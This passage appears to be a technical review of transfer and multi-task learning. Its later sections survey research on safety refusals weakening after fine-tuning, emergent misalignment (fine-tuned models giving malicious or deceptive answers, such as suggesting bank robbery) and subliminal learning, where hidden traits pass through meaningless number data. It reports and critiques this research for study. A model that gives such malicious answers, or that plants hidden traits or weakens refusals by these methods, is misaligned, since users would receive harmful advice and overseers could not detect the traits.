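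Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two nearly parallel coefficient vectors. A source with the target's input covariance helped, while one with a different covariance did harm until it had many more examples. They also proved that, with enough source data, the relative error in the target's coefficients is at most about 6c plus a noise term. Here c is the sine of the angle between the vectors times the condition number of the target inputs, which measures how unevenly those inputs vary. At 11 degrees, 6c exceeds 1 even when the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the guarantee is useful only for much closer tasks.

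One experiment tested the effect of layer width on six text classification tasks. The best shared layer had 100 outputs, while the best separate layers had 1,205 in total, and sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6 to 85.1 per cent. But the gain came from two movie review tasks that draw their sentences from the same collection, so some test sentences for one task may have been in the training data for the other. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.5 per cent. The largest drop, from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent, was on sorting questions by type, the task least like the others.

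### The angle between gradients

As the number of tasks grows, it soon becomes impossible to train every group to find out which tasks compete, so researchers look for signs of competition during a single training run. The simplest sign is the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients, g_a and g_b, with respect to the shared parameters. A small gradient step of size η on task b changes the loss on task a by about −η·g_a·g_b, so the step lowers task a's loss when the cosine is positive and raises it when the cosine is negative.

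A cosine near zero is harder to interpret. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity had an average cosine of −0.0002. The paper takes this as a sign that neither task can help the other, and joint training did harm performance. But when two gradients are at right angles, a small step along one barely changes the other task's loss, so the angle alone doesn't explain the harm. The balance of the data also mattered. The share of variance in hardness that the model explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76 when the number of resistivity examples rose from 5,000 to 25,000.

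Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, use the cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient as a measure of interference. It was about 0.7 in their easier problems, 0.45 in harder ones and 0.3 in the hardest. The number of tasks could explain much of this pattern, since the problems had two, three and eleven tasks. If T gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√T with their average, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven.

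Gradients are also harder to compare when the tasks have different training examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that gradients show how tasks are related only if the tasks share enough examples, with a sharp change at an overlap of about 30 per cent. With too little overlap, differences between the inputs mask differences between the tasks. With enough, gradient similarity correlated with the benefit of joint training (0.71). Differences between inputs still matter when choosing which tasks to train together, because they can themselves cause negative transfer.

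### Looking one step ahead

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect of a step directly. During joint training, they updated the shared parameters using task i alone and recalculated the loss on task j with the same batch of examples. The score is

Z(i→j) = 1 − (loss on j after the step)/(loss on j before the step).

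It is positive if the step helps task j and negative if the step harms it. Suppose the two tasks share a single parameter θ, currently 0, and have losses (θ − 1)² and 10(θ − 2)². Both gradients point the same way, so their cosine is 1.

| Step size | θ after a step on the first task | Score, first → second | θ after a step on the second task | Score, second → first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
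| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.4 | −0.96 |

The small step on the second task greatly lowers the first task's loss. The larger step overshoots the first task's solution and nearly doubles its loss, although the second task's own loss falls from 40 to 1.6. The score depends on how far the step goes and how the other task's loss curves. The cosine depends on neither, so it is 1 in all four cases.

Fifty and colleagues averaged the scores over training and, for groups of three or more tasks, over pairs of tasks, then searched for the groups with the highest total score. On the five tasks Standley and colleagues had used, these groups gave a test loss 10.0 per cent lower than training all five together in one network, but only 1.5 per cent lower than training each task separately.

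The groupings used two or three networks instead of one, but the extra parameters do not explain the gain, because random groupings with the same number of networks were only about half a per cent better than a single network for all the tasks. Grouping by gradient cosine worked just as well on these tasks as grouping by the look-ahead score, but took 140 more GPU hours.

Choosing partners by the look-ahead score gave the best partner for two of nine facial attributes and the worst for one. The score depends on the training settings as well as the tasks. Fifty and colleagues trained all 511 possible groups under three settings and found that the best groupings at twice the usual learning rate were 1.2 to 3.2 per cent worse than the best at the usual rate.

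### Learning from random groups

Averaging over pairs misses effects that appear only in larger groups. Two sources might each help the target when trained with it alone, but compete for the same shared features when trained together. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, therefore measured each source in the company of others, in four steps:

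1. Draw random sets of sources, all of the same size, such as five.
2. Train a network on each set together with the target, and record the target's validation loss.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this loss as the sum of one score for each source in the set.
4. Keep the sources with scores below a threshold, and choose the threshold by validation.

A source gets a low score if the target tends to do well in the sets that contain it. If the average target loss is 0.52 over the sets with source A and 0.47 over the sets with source B, B will usually get the lower score, even if A looked better on its own. But the regression adds up the scores, so it can't represent a pair of sources that works well only in combination. Adding a term for every pair would require many more training runs.

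Li and colleagues proved that the number of sets needed grows only slightly faster than the number of sources, and in practice eight sets per source were enough. In one test, the target task was predicting incomes in one US state, and the sources were the other 50 states in the data. Over four such targets, the method's predictions of whether a set would help or harm had an average F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Methods based on pairs did much worse. On five text datasets, selecting sources this way gave results 6.4 per cent better on average than training on all of them.

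The number of training runs needed before training the final networks differs greatly between the methods:

| Tasks | Every group | Single tasks and pairs | Look-ahead score | Random groups, for one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 | 1 | 72 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 | 1 | 152 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 1,275 | 1 | 392 |

The single look-ahead run takes longer than an ordinary run because it recalculates the losses, but on the five vision tasks it needed 2,008 fewer GPU hours than training the pairs. Training random groups is efficient for one target, but covering 50 targets would take nearly 20,000 runs.

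Standley and colleagues tried stopping every run early, which cut training time about twentyfold. But early and final losses correlated at only 0.49, and the resulting groupings were usually worse. More recent methods replace some of the runs with estimates. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) describes a way to estimate the results for larger groups from gradients. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman and Mukhopadhyay (2026) train predictors on the measured gains of a limited number of groups to turn a gradient score into a forecast of the actual gain.

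### Measuring similarity through the learner

The look-ahead score and the random groups come with little theory about the error on new data. Wang, Mendez and colleagues (2022), in *Gap Minimization for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer*, proposed a measure that also depends on the learner but appears in a bound on risk. Let h_s and h_t be the predictors that the learner finds from the source and the target separately. The performance gap is

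(source loss of h_t − source loss of h_s) + (target loss of h_s − target loss of h_t),

where each loss is measured on the training data and may include part of the learner's penalty on large coefficients. If h_t loses 0.25 on the source against 0.10 for h_s, and h_s loses 0.30 on the target against 0.20 for h_t, the gap is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

The Cross-Learning Score also tests each predictor on the other task, but it doesn't subtract the loss of that task's own predictor. This is why it wrongly rejected a source that had the same best classifier as the target but 40 per cent random labels. With plenty of data, the performance gap for that source would be zero when measured in error rates.

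For a linear predictor h trained on both tasks, with a penalty of strength ω on its squared length, Wang and colleagues proved that

|h|² ≤ gap/(2ω) + (|h_s|² + |h_t|²)/2.

In this version, the losses in the gap exclude the penalty. If h_s and h_t have length 1 and ω is 0.1, a gap of 0.25 limits the length of h to 1.5, while a gap of 0 limits it to 1. A shorter predictor has a lower maximum loss, which tightens the bound on target risk.

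The learner can calculate the gap from its labelled examples, unlike λ in the divergence bound. But the bound on risk also contains a discrepancy between the two labelled distributions, which is hard to estimate and remains in the bound even when the gap is small. The gap is defined only for tasks with the same kind of label, so it can't be used to compare depth estimation with edge detection.

### When an auxiliary task helps

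An auxiliary task is one that the learner trains on only to improve the main task. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, worked out exactly when this helps in linear regression. Suppose the two tasks have labels for the same N inputs, the learner fits one coefficient vector to both, and the auxiliary loss has weight w relative to the main one. Let σ_m² and σ_a² be the noise variances of the main and auxiliary labels, let D be the excess risk on the main task of the auxiliary task's true coefficients, and let v = d/(N − d − 1). The auxiliary task helps if and only if

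w · (v·(σ_a² − σ_m²) + D) < 2v·σ_m².

With d = 100, N = 1,101, both noise variances equal to 1 and D = 0.05, v is 0.1 and any weight below 4 helps. The best weight is 0.67, which cuts the excess risk from 0.10 to 0.06. With 10,101 examples, only weights below 0.4 help, and the best weight cuts the risk from 0.010 to 0.0086. This is the same trade-off as with two means, and the best mixture has the same formula. Liu and colleagues also showed how to find the best weights for several auxiliary tasks and how to estimate them from data.

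Their second result is for a linear network with a separate head for each task and a shared layer of width q, which is smaller than the number of tasks. With noise of variance 1, and leaving out constants, the excess risk on the main task is at most

s² + (|w_m|/(r − 1))² + (d/(r − 1)² + q)/N.

Here s measures how much of the tasks' weighted coefficient vectors doesn't fit into q directions, and w_m is the main task's vector. The signal-to-noise ratio r, which must be above 1, measures how clearly the q strongest directions stand out from the rest relative to the noise.

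The auxiliary tasks are certain to help if this bound, including its constants, is below the risk of learning the main task alone, which is about d/N. With d = 100, N = 1,000, q = 1, a main vector of length 1 and s = 0, the formula gives 0.12 at r = 4, which is no better than the 0.10 from learning alone, but 0.012 at r = 11. Giving more weight to clean, well-aligned auxiliary tasks raises r and lowers s.

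Liu and colleagues describe this as the first sufficient condition for such networks that can be met. In a simulation with one auxiliary task, the bound fell below the risk of single-task learning. Strictly, the theorem requires the ratio to be at least r for every draw of the noise, which Gaussian noise can't satisfy because it has no upper limit.

An auxiliary task can help even if it tells the learner nothing new about the solution. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, studied networks that see a fresh example at every step, so the remaining error comes from noisy labels that keep the parameters moving around the optimum. In a linear network with equally noisy tasks, small steps and an auxiliary weight of w, the error is

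1 − ρ²·w(1 − w)/(1 + w)

times the error without the auxiliary task, where ρ is the correlation between the two heads. The best weight is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation. The largest possible gain is about 17 per cent at ρ = 1 and 4 per cent at ρ = 0.5. A weight above 1 does harm unless ρ is 0.

### Better groups or better weights

If tasks compete because one of them dominates training, changing the weights of their losses may be enough. Specialised optimisers adjust the weights or the gradients at every step. Gama and Grassi compared the best of these with equal weights and with fixed weights taken from an optimiser's own run. The table shows the average performance relative to separate networks:

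| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping digits, one to classify and one to redraw | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules, eleven properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Well-chosen fixed weights nearly matched the best optimiser on all three problems. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies with similar findings and notes that the remaining difficulty is finding good weights with little compute. A grid search becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

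The joint network predicted the eleven molecular properties more than 50 per cent worse than separate networks did, even with the best weights. Splitting the properties into groups might work better, but Gama and Grassi did not try it.

The evidence that learned groupings beat other groupings is fairly consistent. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* reports that gradient similarity improved groupings by 3 to 4 per cent, and Ayman and Mukhopadhyay report better groupings than earlier methods on several benchmarks. It is less clear whether groupings also beat well-tuned weights. Fifty and colleagues found that their groupings did better than three methods that adjust weights or gradients during training, but those methods had only one network, and the comparison did not include tuned fixed weights. A fair test would give both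 approaches the same total network size and the same computation for tuning.

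## Language models: how fine-tuning on one task affects others

A pretrained language model has learned to predict words in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of what they want it to do. Fine-tuning on one task can help or harm performance on another. It can also change how the model answers questions that seem unrelated to the examples.

### Thirty-three language tasks

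*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is something like a *Taskonomy* for language. Vu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model of the time with 110 million parameters, on a source task and then on a target task. They compared the result with BERT fine-tuned on the target task alone. They used 33 tasks, eleven of each of three kinds: classifying or scoring texts, answering questions, and labelling the words in a sentence, for example as nouns or verbs.

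They ran every pair with different amounts of data, more than 3,000 combinations in all. The table shows the average relative gain from the best source of the same type as the target:

| Target tasks | All data for both tasks | All source data, 1,000 target examples | 1,000 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 6.3% | 56.9% | 23.7% |
| Question answering | 9.5% | 63.3% | 49.3% |
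| Word labelling | 0.5% | 20.9% | 10.2% |

As in the two-means problem, borrowed data helped most when target data were scarce. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of transfer, because they describe the best of ten sources, which Vu and colleagues picked using the same scores that measure the gain. Relative gains also look large when the starting score is low; for example, a rise from 10 to 16 points is a gain of 60 per cent.

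The size of the source dataset mattered less when target data were scarce. In that case, the best source for a small paraphrase dataset was a sentence-similarity dataset with 7,000 examples, ahead of two logical-inference datasets with 393,000 and 570,000. Other results are harder to explain. For example, learning to tag parts of speech greatly helped with DROP, a question-answering task with little obvious connection to grammar.

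To predict the best source, Vu and colleagues tried two task embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a task. The text embedding averages BERT's features over all the inputs and ignores the labels. The task embedding adapts the Fisher-information fingerprint of Task2Vec to BERT. They ranked the sources by the cosine between their embeddings and the target's, then looked up where the true best source came in the ranking. With 32 candidates, a random ranking would put it at 16.5 on average. With full source data and 1,000 target examples, the average positions were:

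| Target tasks | Largest dataset first | Text embedding | Task embedding | Both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Word labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The embeddings clearly contain information about transfer, but finding the best source task would still require trying several. For text classification, the embeddings were only slightly better than choosing a source by dataset size. Neither embedding reflected the link between grammar and DROP. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, even though transfer from one task to another may work better than the reverse.

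### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026) argues in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* that two properties of the model's features explain most of the variation in transfer, while classical divergences between input distributions do not.

The first is the feature overlap rate (FOR). Take the subspace that the source task's feature vectors span, and calculate what share of each target vector's squared length lies inside it. FOR is the average share. If the source features all lie along the first axis, the target vector (3, 4) has a share of 9/25, or 0.36. The second is effective task complexity (ETC). If the target task is a mixture of subtasks with proportions π_1, …, π_K, then

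ETC = Σ π_i · log(1/π_i),

which is 0 for a single subtask and largest when all K are equally common. The bound on target risk is

R_t ≤ R_s + α(1 − FOR) + β·ETC + √((KL + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where α and β are constants and the last term is the usual PAC-Bayesian one for n source examples.

This bound cannot hold in general. Suppose the source and target have the same inputs and a single subtask, but opposite labels. Then FOR is 1 and ETC is 0, so with enough source data the bound puts the target risk of a perfect source classifier near 0, when it is really 1. The formula has no counterpart to the joint error λ, which accounts for this case in the divergence bound. The proof also relies on √(1 − FOR) being at most 1 − FOR, which is false whenever FOR is strictly between 0 and 1. Gao adds the ETC term "heuristically".

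FOR and ETC could still be useful predictors. Gao fine-tuned BERT on one of three source tasks and tested it on a different task without further training, for six pairs of tasks. In a linear regression, FOR and ETC together explained 83 per cent of the variance in target error. But with only six pairs, two predictors made of random numbers would explain 40 per cent on average, and by a standard test they would explain at least 83 per cent about 7 per cent of the time.

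The regression results also don't match the values that Gao lists for the six pairs. Repeating the regressions on those values gives:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained, as reported | Recalculated from the listed values |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between average features) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| FOR | 0.71 | 0.94 |
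| ETC | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| FOR and ETC | 0.83 | 0.97 |

On the listed values, a classical distance does about as well as feature overlap. The ETC values are also puzzling, because some are higher than should be possible. Gao set the number of subtasks equal to the number of labels, so the ETC of a task with two labels can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. The four values listed for such tasks range from 0.89 to 1.18, and the highest is above the limit in either base. The claim that structural measures succeed where divergences fail therefore needs a new test with many more pairs.

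### Larger models and guarantees

Gao also proposes that mismatched features do less damage in larger models. Gao assumes this effect in the theory by dividing α and β by a quantity that grows with model size, and does not derive it. In the experiment, replacing BERT with a larger version cut the error by 10 to 12 per cent on all six pairs, but the larger model may simply be better at everything. The experiment had no baseline trained on target data alone, so it can't show whether negative transfer became less common.

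The case for looking at features instead of inputs is stronger in simpler models. *Features are fate* analyses deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. It shows how the number of target examples and the overlap between the target and the learned features determine whether transfer beats training from scratch. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) develops a similar theory for nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width.

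*Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) guards against harmful transfer without measuring overlap. It keeps the pretrained features frozen and trains a second set of features on the target data. In the hospital example, the frozen features might describe inflammation while the new outcome depends on kidney function. The head can then give the frozen features no weight and use the new ones. If the frozen features are useful, the new ones only have to supply what is missing.

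The guarantee is that the error falls at least as fast as when training from scratch, up to logarithmic factors, and faster when the pretrained features are informative. It concerns only the rate, so the error on a particular dataset can still be somewhat higher than without transfer. The paper describes its theory as the first to ensure protection against negative transfer, but Trans-Lasso and the shortlist methods already had comparable guarantees for simpler predictors. The guarantee also covers only the target task, so it doesn't limit how fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on other tasks.

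### Safety training and later fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. If someone else later fine-tunes the model, this can weaken its refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the damage depends on how similar the safety-training data are to the fine-tuning data.

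They started from Llama 2 models without safety training and trained them on ordinary instruction data plus a set of safety examples. They chose the safety examples by comparing the model's internal features for each one with its features for a task it would be fine-tuned on later. One version of the model got the most similar examples, another the least similar and a third a random selection, with either 1,000 or 5,000 examples per set. They then fine-tuned each version on the later task and measured the share of unsafe answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. Two of the later tasks used small datasets chosen because they damage safety, and the other two used ordinary datasets of general instructions and conversation summaries.

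Models with similar safety data usually ended up less safe. In the main comparisons, without any extra protection, the averages over the four tasks and two amounts of safety data were:

| Model | Gap in unsafe answers before the later fine-tuning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 13 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 6.9 points |

The gap is the percentage of unsafe answers with similar safety data minus the percentage with dissimilar data. In the larger model, most of the gap existed before the later fine-tuning, so it can't measure how well the safety training lasted. In the smaller model, the gap grew, but in one of the eight comparisons it had the opposite sign. The published percentages are consistent with about 300 test requests, which would give each percentage a standard error of up to 3 points.

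The later fine-tuning had a much bigger effect than the choice of safety data. After the smaller model was trained on 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning it on general instructions raised its share of unsafe answers from about 7 per cent to between 40 and 45 per cent, whichever safety data it had. The choice of safety data may help, but mixing safety examples into the later data helped more. When they made up 3 per cent of the total, the share of unsafe answers fell to 17 per cent for the model with dissimilar safety data and 28 per cent for the one with similar data.

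Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples is easier to overwrite with more examples from the same range. Their experiment didn't test this. If they are right, similarity would do harm here, although it helps in most transfer learning. The later task would reuse the same features for a different purpose, much as two tasks compete for a narrow shared layer.

### Emergent misalignment

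Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. No comparison of the tasks would have predicted this change.

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and found that training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

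They also produced the misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. A score carries far less information than a text, so the original result can't be fully explained by the model picking up traits of another model from the flawed answers it wrote. Removing the misalignment caused by training on insecure code took only about 200 harmless examples.

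### Explanations and tests

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers might strengthen its tendency to imitate villains in general, because that is an easy way to make such answers more likely.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. Among the features that became more active after fine-tuning, they found one that responds to toxic characters. Adding its direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. This is causal evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning works through this feature alone.

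In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found stories about villains and domination. The search is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the models would lack the features without those documents.

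In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose instead that misalignment spreads to prompts similar to the fine-tuning prompts, with similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activity on the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from this average. Another model scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Prompts closer to the average got more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

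Single answers are harder to predict than this correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In all four datasets except insecure code, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

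In their other tests, they changed the training data or the model itself. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average. Another test contradicted an earlier claim that all misaligned models share one internal direction. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5 per cent of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

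They also argue against the persona account, because models that were simply told to act evil did not show the same link between distance and harm. The correlation averaged −0.08 in these models, compared with −0.75 in the fine-tuned versions. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the fine-tuned version of the model at −0.66 had almost the same correlation, −0.65. A persona that comes from an instruction may also work differently from one that comes from training. The two accounts could both be partly right, with persona features determining what the harmful answers are like and distance determining which prompts bring them out.

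Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, support the part about distance. They too could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in overlapping directions on the training and test prompts.

### How general the effect is

Some early findings depended on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After only 40 safe examples the misalignment disappeared, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also found that a sudden change in the trained parameters, which earlier work had taken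 as a sign that misalignment was beginning, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

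(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Model | Parameters | All eight behaviours | Deception only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 |
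| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size has no clear relation to the effect, so using a larger model does not reliably protect against this kind of unwanted transfer. The values for deception look high partly because the models already deceived often. For a model that starts at 0.5, a value of 0.425 means an increase to about 0.71. Ministral 3 also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may explain some of its high score.

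Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the harm came from the bad answers. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 may have avoided this harm because, in 48 of its 64 layers, fine-tuning did not change the component that passes information between words. They ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

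They also checked the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. Models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, yet their discrimination scores had risen by 0.18. Whether a study finds any transfer can therefore depend on its test questions. Domingues and colleagues add that the competing explanations rest on different models, datasets and training methods, so they are hard to test against one another.

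### Traits that pass through numbers

Insecure code is at least harmful in itself. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data are meaningless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
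2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Researchers first thought the effect required a shared model, but later work reports transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

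A two-parameter example shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model's output on number prompts is a + b and its preference for cats is a, with both parameters starting at 0. In a teacher copy, a is changed to 0.1, so its output on number prompts is also 0.1. A student copy that starts at a = b = 0 and learns to match this output by gradient descent changes both parameters equally and ends at a = b = 0.05. It therefore picks up half of the teacher's preference for cats from the numbers alone. If the student were instead a different model, whose output on number prompts depended on b and a third parameter c, it could match the numbers without changing a.

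The same reasoning works with any number of parameters. Let Δ be the small parameter change that made the teacher different, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to the parameters. Under squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its inner product with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. If Δ was a gradient step towards the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step can't reduce the trait.

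This argument applies to teachers with changed parameters. In many experiments, including those of Nief and colleagues, only the teacher's prompt differs, so the argument doesn't cover them directly. It also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. If a thousand parameters affected the numbers equally, the student would acquire only a thousandth of the trait.

Nief and colleagues tested when the effect occurs in small open models. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction of limited rank to each weight matrix. A higher rank lets the correction change the matrix in more ways. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

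The prompt mattered just as much. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4 per cent when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only to 12.9 per cent when the test had no instruction. For cats and eagles, switching on the correction only at the word "Qwen", the model's name in that instruction, restored most of the effect.

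They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That is well supported for the models they tested, but the most reliable examples in the original work came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those examples too.

Researchers have also proposed explanations of how numbers can carry a preference. One hypothesis is that raising the probability of "cat" inevitably raises that of certain unrelated numbers. Another group traced the effect to the few positions in each sequence where teacher and student would choose different numbers. When the group left those positions out of the training, the effect disappeared. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as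 strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They take this as a sign that the signal depends on the structure of the weights and has little to do with meaning, though the experiment doesn't identify the structure.

### Similarity inside the model

Insecure code and advice on making money have almost nothing in common as text, and neither do random numbers and cats. Each pair is similar only in relation to a particular model. Developers already take this into account to some extent when they choose fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues list three kinds of measure in use: how predictable an example is to the model, how close the model's internal features for the example are to those for the target task, and how well the example's gradient matches the target's.

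Even measures based on a model's internals can miss differences between datasets that affect the result of fine-tuning. The distance that Li and colleagues used depends only on the prompts, so good and bad medical advice given in answer to the same questions are equally far from every test prompt. Yet only the bad advice causes misalignment. The distance can therefore help predict where misalignment will appear, but not whether it will. The divergence bound needs λ because the divergence, too, depends only on the inputs.

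The distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random characters to a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but the correlation between this change and the distance was close to zero. A direction fitted to the model's answers did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to warn of harm before training.

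Gradients depend on the answers as well as the prompts, so they are a more promising basis for such a warning. In one experiment, Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference by adding a known direction to its internal activity. The gradients of the resulting training data correlated with that direction, even though the preference was invisible in the text. An auditor could check for a suspected trait this way, but would first have to know its direction.
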